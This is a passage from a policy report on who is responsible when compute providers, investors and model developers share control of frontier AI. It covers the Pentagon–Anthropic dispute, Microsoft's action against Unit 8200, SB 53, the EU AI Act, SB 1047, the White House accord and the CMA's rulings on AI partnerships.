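The order reportedly followed from the weakness in Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had taken to the White House. Some reports suggest the researchers told Anthropic first, which would have given it time to respond before the government did, though it's unclear how much. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities Fable had revealed were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for a model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that the usual remedy was to tell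 the company and let it fix the problem, and complained that nothing about the government's method was public.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The models had been unavailable for 18 days.

Every company had to comply, so the separation between developer and cloud companies made little practical difference. But Anthropic's claim about rival models implies that an American attacker who wanted help finding software flaws could have used one of those models instead.

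### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute began on August 6, 2025, when the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022 and collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said officers had used it to prepare airstrikes.

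The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They also reported that the unit's commander had met Satya Nadella in late 2021 to discuss moving secret material to Azure. Microsoft said Nadella hadn't known what kind of data the unit planned to store. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

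Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the *Guardian*'s report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Executives reportedly worried that some staff in Israel had not told them everything they knew about the unit's work. As at Google and Transocean, one part of Microsoft may have held information that another part needed.

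On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services, including certain cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including those on the ministry's use of AI services and the amount of Azure storage it used in the Netherlands.

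Smith said Microsoft had not read any of the customer's data. Its reviewers examined the company's own records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records could show how much data the ministry stored, but could give only indirect evidence of its contents. According to the *Guardian*, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. The same space could hold about 5 million hours of high-definition video, or ordinary office backups. Staff messages could provide more detail because Microsoft's engineers had helped build parts of the system, but they covered only what the customer had told Microsoft.

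Smith credited the *Guardian* with providing information that Microsoft couldn't obtain itself because it had promised its customers privacy. Without the leaks, the company might never have learned enough to act. A cloud company could avoid depending on leaks by reading customers' files whenever it suspected misuse, but hospitals, banks and dissidents also rely on its promise not to.

### Whether the data simply moved

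Microsoft took seven weeks to act after the *Guardian*'s first report. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, so the storage Microsoft shut off may already have been largely empty. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army commented, and the *Guardian* did not establish that the transfer had taken place.

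Amazon might have had less freedom than Microsoft to object. Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under the Project Nimbus contract. The *Guardian* later reported that this contract forbids them to suspend or withdraw access, even if an agency breaks their terms of service. If Unit 8200 did move its data to Amazon, the surveillance would have continued with a new supplier despite Microsoft's action, possibly under fewer restrictions.

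The action may still have had some effect. The unit lost some AI services and had to rebuild parts of its system elsewhere, which probably took time. An anonymous Israeli official told the Associated Press that the army's operations would not suffer, but officials would probably say this either way. Microsoft also showed other military customers that it would enforce the surveillance rule, at least after public exposure. A group of Microsoft workers that had protested the company's contracts welcomed the decision but complained that it covered only a few services for one unit. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

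Anthropic's refusal also mainly changed who supplied the Pentagon, which needed only one willing replacement and soon had several. Accepting "all lawful uses" would have ended Anthropic's two bans too, so the refusal didn't cause their loss. The refusal's practical effect depends on what the new suppliers' contracts allow and whether their models can reliably do the work Anthropic had banned. The Pentagon hasn't said it plans to use AI for either purpose.

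The designation may have had a larger effect than the refusal, because the remaining suppliers saw what could happen to them if they refused. This makes Judge Henderson's concern about Anthropic's replacement important. When a customer can choose among several suppliers, a limit holds only if all of them insist on it, and each is now less likely to do so.

Heim and colleagues' four roles show how little the compute providers checked in any of these cases.

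| Role | Pentagon dispute | Export order | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each version of Claude | Not at issue | Microsoft stored the recordings |
| Recording | Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see | Account records, which seldom show a user's nationality | Microsoft's records of storage and AI use |
| Verifying | No known check on the two bans | Amazon's researchers tested the model, not its customers | Microsoft reviewed its own records after press reports |
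| Enforcing | The Pentagon removed Claude, but nobody enforced Anthropic's bans | Anthropic and Amazon cut off all users | Microsoft disabled some services |

The security controls that keep spies out of a military system also keep out the company whose rules apply there, which can make it harder to verify compliance.

### The four questions when the customer is a military

The military customer knows how it uses the technology, but the supplier may not. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and relied on remarks from contractors. Microsoft knew how much storage and which services its customer used, and some of its staff knew more. Both companies learned of a possible problem only because someone spoke about it.

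Anthropic could refuse new terms or withhold its next model, but it couldn't stop a model the Pentagon already had. Microsoft owned the machines, so it could disable services itself. Owning compute therefore gave the supplier much more power to restrain the customer, though the customer could get around it by moving its data first. If Microsoft had frozen the data when it began its review, Unit 8200 could not have taken the recordings elsewhere. But the power to freeze a customer's data would worry every government that rents foreign computers, and many would avoid the provider.

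Anthropic's restraint was much more expensive than Microsoft's. Microsoft gave up some sales to one unit and kept the rest of the relationship. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the government's response would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much, because other customers might leave too.

A company that owns both compute and models could face a larger threat than Anthropic did. If Google refused to let the Pentagon use Gemini for surveillance, the Pentagon could threaten Google's cloud contracts as well. Google could afford to lose that business more easily than most companies, but its cloud managers would have a reason to oppose the refusal, unlike managers at a separate developer.

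Both companies had to defend their decisions, but not to the people the limits were supposed to protect. Anthropic answered to the Pentagon and two courts for keeping its bans, and Microsoft answered to journalists, its employees and the Israeli government. An American the military used Claude to watch, or a Palestinian whose calls were stored on Azure, has no contract with either company, and secrecy would usually keep them from learning which company had supplied the technology.

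## Which company the law holds responsible

Laws on advanced AI put nearly all their duties on the company that trained the model. A company that only supplied the compute or bought shares usually has none. The exceptions depend on a few definitions. Suppose Larch trained its model on Northgate's chips, using 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations. Northgate sells the model in its catalogue and owns a 15% non-voting stake in Larch.

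### California

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Larch fits this definition because it started and directed the training. Northgate probably doesn't count as having trained the model, even though the training ran on its machines.

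Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Larch earns in less than three hours.

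A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", but the Act does not define "control". The law firm Steptoe says in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. A 15% non-voting stake would be weak grounds for saying that Northgate controls Larch.

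The question matters mainly for young companies. If Larch's model went on sale on December 1, Larch would earn $270 million that year and avoid the heavier duties for all of the next year, when it would earn $3.24 billion. If Northgate counted as an affiliate, Larch would have those duties from January 1. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the threshold on their own.

The duty to report incidents falls on Larch even when Northgate has the evidence. Suppose a customer used the model to help make a chemical weapon and then released the weapon. Northgate's logs might connect the attack to the model weeks before Larch heard about it. Larch's 15 days to report start when it discovers the incident, and the Act doesn't require Northgate to tell Larch or the state. Northgate could report the incident voluntarily, because the state must accept reports from members of the public. The compute contract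 could also require Northgate to notify Larch.

The wrong dose would fall outside these rules because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with weapons. SB 53 also creates no downstream liability for developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, so the patient would have to rely on ordinary liability law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, so the law would have given Anthropic little support against the Pentagon.

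Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Larch probably deploys its model when it gives Northgate the model to sell. A trial like Microsoft's in India would be harder to classify, because Microsoft could call a trial with a small number of users an evaluation. Those users would still get answers from a model that nobody had reviewed.

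Compute providers that train their own frontier models are also frontier developers, so they must publish a report when they deploy "a new frontier model". The wording doesn't specify that the model must be their own. Read literally, the law would require Google to publish a report on each new Claude model added to its catalogue, which legislators probably didn't intend.

### New York and Illinois

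New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but its duties fall on developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments replaced a test based on compute with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. That department already requires banks to check the security of their outside suppliers, so it may be quicker than most regulators to ask Larch about Northgate.

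Illinois also counts affiliates' revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Unlike the other two states, it requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). To judge whether Larch's safeguards worked, an auditor would probably need to see how Northgate screens requests and keeps logs, so Larch would be wise to secure that access in its contract before the first audit.

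A developer couldn't avoid these laws by moving to another state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. By the same reasoning, Larch is the provider of the model in Northgate's catalogue.

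Northgate could become a provider by heavily modifying Larch's model. The threshold in the guidelines is one-third of the original training compute, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations for this model. Microsoft is more likely than Amazon to reach this threshold because, as BCLP explains, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology, while Amazon mainly distributes Anthropic's models.

Larch has to document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It must also secure "the physical infrastructure of the model", although Northgate owns the buildings and employs the guards. Larch can meet that duty only through its contract with Northgate, so the EU rule gives it a reason to negotiate security terms.

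These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its withdrawal and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw Larch's model would go to Larch, which would have to ask Northgate to carry it out.

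A separate EU directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software, that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient in Europe could claim against the maker of a defective product and the maker of a defective component. Larch's model might count as a component of Pell's assistant. Northgate would probably be liable only if its own service was at fault, for example if it ran a corrupted copy of the model.

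### If Northgate buys Larch

Suppose Northgate buys the whole of Larch and keeps it as a subsidiary. Northgate has annual revenue of $200 billion.

| | Northgate owns 15% without votes | Northgate owns all of Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer under the state laws | Larch | Larch |
| Revenue that counts in California | Larch's, plus Northgate's if a 15% stake amounts to control | Both companies' |
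| Northgate's staff use the model | Probably deployment, with a public report | Probably internal use, with a confidential summary |
| Provider in the EU | Larch | Larch, unless Northgate sells the model as its own |
| 3% of turnover in the EU | About $97 million | About $97 million, or $6 billion if Northgate's turnover counts |

California would count Northgate's revenue when deciding how much to require of Larch, but Larch would still face the penalties. Northgate would become the developer only if it absorbed Larch and trained the next model under its own name. In Europe, it is unclear whether a fine on a subsidiary could reflect its parent's turnover.

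The purchase could make some risks less visible to the public. Before the purchase, Larch would have to publish a report if it gave Northgate's staff a new model for their own work. Afterwards, this would probably count as internal use, since SB 53 doesn't define a third party. Coase noticed the same gap in sales taxes, which apply to sales between firms but not to transfers within one. Larch would still have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but California exempts these from its public records law.

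However, the state might learn of incidents sooner. If Northgate absorbed Larch, the logs would be the developer's own records, and Northgate could hardly argue that it had not discovered what its own staff had found. Its lawyers could still make that argument if Larch stayed a subsidiary.

### SB 1047 and the compute provider's own duties

California came close to regulating compute providers directly. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put duties on anyone operating a computing cluster that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and train AI. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

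- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly the resources the customer was using to train or run models

Northgate would have had to keep a record of what Larch was doing and maintain a working switch. The bill did not require Northgate to inspect Larch's safety tests, so it wouldn't have learned about the wrong dose. The duties also applied only when there was a customer. If Northgate had trained the model itself, it would have had a developer's duties, but no outside company would have checked its purpose or held a second switch.

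Newsom's main objection, which applied to the whole bill, was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair point about which models to regulate, but a compute provider can measure a customer's compute use without reading its data, and it can't easily tell whether a small model is dangerous. A compute threshold therefore suits a provider's duties better than a developer's.

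Opponents also objected that the customer checks duplicated federal work. The Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The rule was still a proposal when Newsom vetoed the bill, and it would not have covered an American customer like Larch.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, imposes no duties on operators of private clusters. The only cluster it provides for is CalCompute, a public one that a consortium is supposed to plan if the state provides the money.

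### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026 also does not cover compute providers as such. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises internal controls to monitor for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

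The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle doesn't cover a company's responsibility for models it hosts or finances. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

At a meeting on December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls in place. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI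 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to it. OpenAI's auditor may therefore want Microsoft's records of how Azure customers use GPT, even though Microsoft has promised the White House nothing under the accord.

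Both companies have made other promises, almost all about models they develop themselves. They signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Microsoft also agreed in May 2026, along with Google and xAI, to let the US government evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The article doesn't list Amazon among them.

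The state laws apply to Microsoft and Amazon as developers if they train a model above the threshold. As hosts of Claude and GPT, the two companies have mainly contractual duties, plus any that ordinary liability law imposes.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

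- **The FRONTIER Act** has duties that depend on a developer's size, including audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors presented it in July as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
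- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

None of the published descriptions includes a duty on a company that only supplies compute. The proposals could still affect Northgate indirectly. If the regulator blocked Larch's model, Northgate would presumably have to stop serving it. Under a licensing system, Northgate would also have good reason to ask for proof of approval before adding a model to its catalogue. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the law would require it to ask.

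### Whether a partnership amounts to control

California left "control" undefined, but British competition officials have had to decide what it means for AI partnerships. UK merger law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, which an investor can have with well under half the votes. Next is de facto control, where the investor effectively decides policy. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. Officials can review a deal that moves an investor up a level if the companies are large enough in the UK.

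The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided not to open a full investigation into any of the three main partnerships, but for different reasons:

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the companies did not meet the test based on their share of supply |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
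| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not moved up to de facto control |

The Amazon decision is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence over Anthropic. The Microsoft decision suggests that Microsoft was more than a passive investor. The CMA also considered the January 2025 change that let OpenAI use other clouds, and warned against reading its decision as clearing the partnership of competition concerns.

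The CMA clearly found that the investor lacked influence only in its Google decision, and the facts have changed since. Google now owns a larger stake in Anthropic, still without voting rights, and sells it far more compute. Although the relationship is much bigger, the CMA might reach the same conclusion today because Anthropic has three other large suppliers.

A finding that an investor doesn't control a developer weakens the case for making the investor pay for everything the developer does wrong. If Google can't influence a release, making it liable would mostly raise the price of the funding and chips it supplies. As in the earlier example of compute on credit, a higher price can make a developer less careful when the financier can't check the developer's precautions.

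The case for holding a compute provider responsible for its own actions is much less affected, because merger law is about who can steer a company's commercial policy. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, keeps the logs and can cut off a customer, and it could do all of this without owning any Anthropic shares. In an emergency, being able to switch off a model within hours may be more useful than a seat on the board.

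Tying safety duties to control would also discourage investors from asking for safety rights, for the same reason that the Standard Oil case may discourage detailed safety conditions. Duties like those in SB 1047 would avoid this problem because they would apply to every large provider with a customer training a frontier model, regardless of what shares the provider owned or how few questions it asked.
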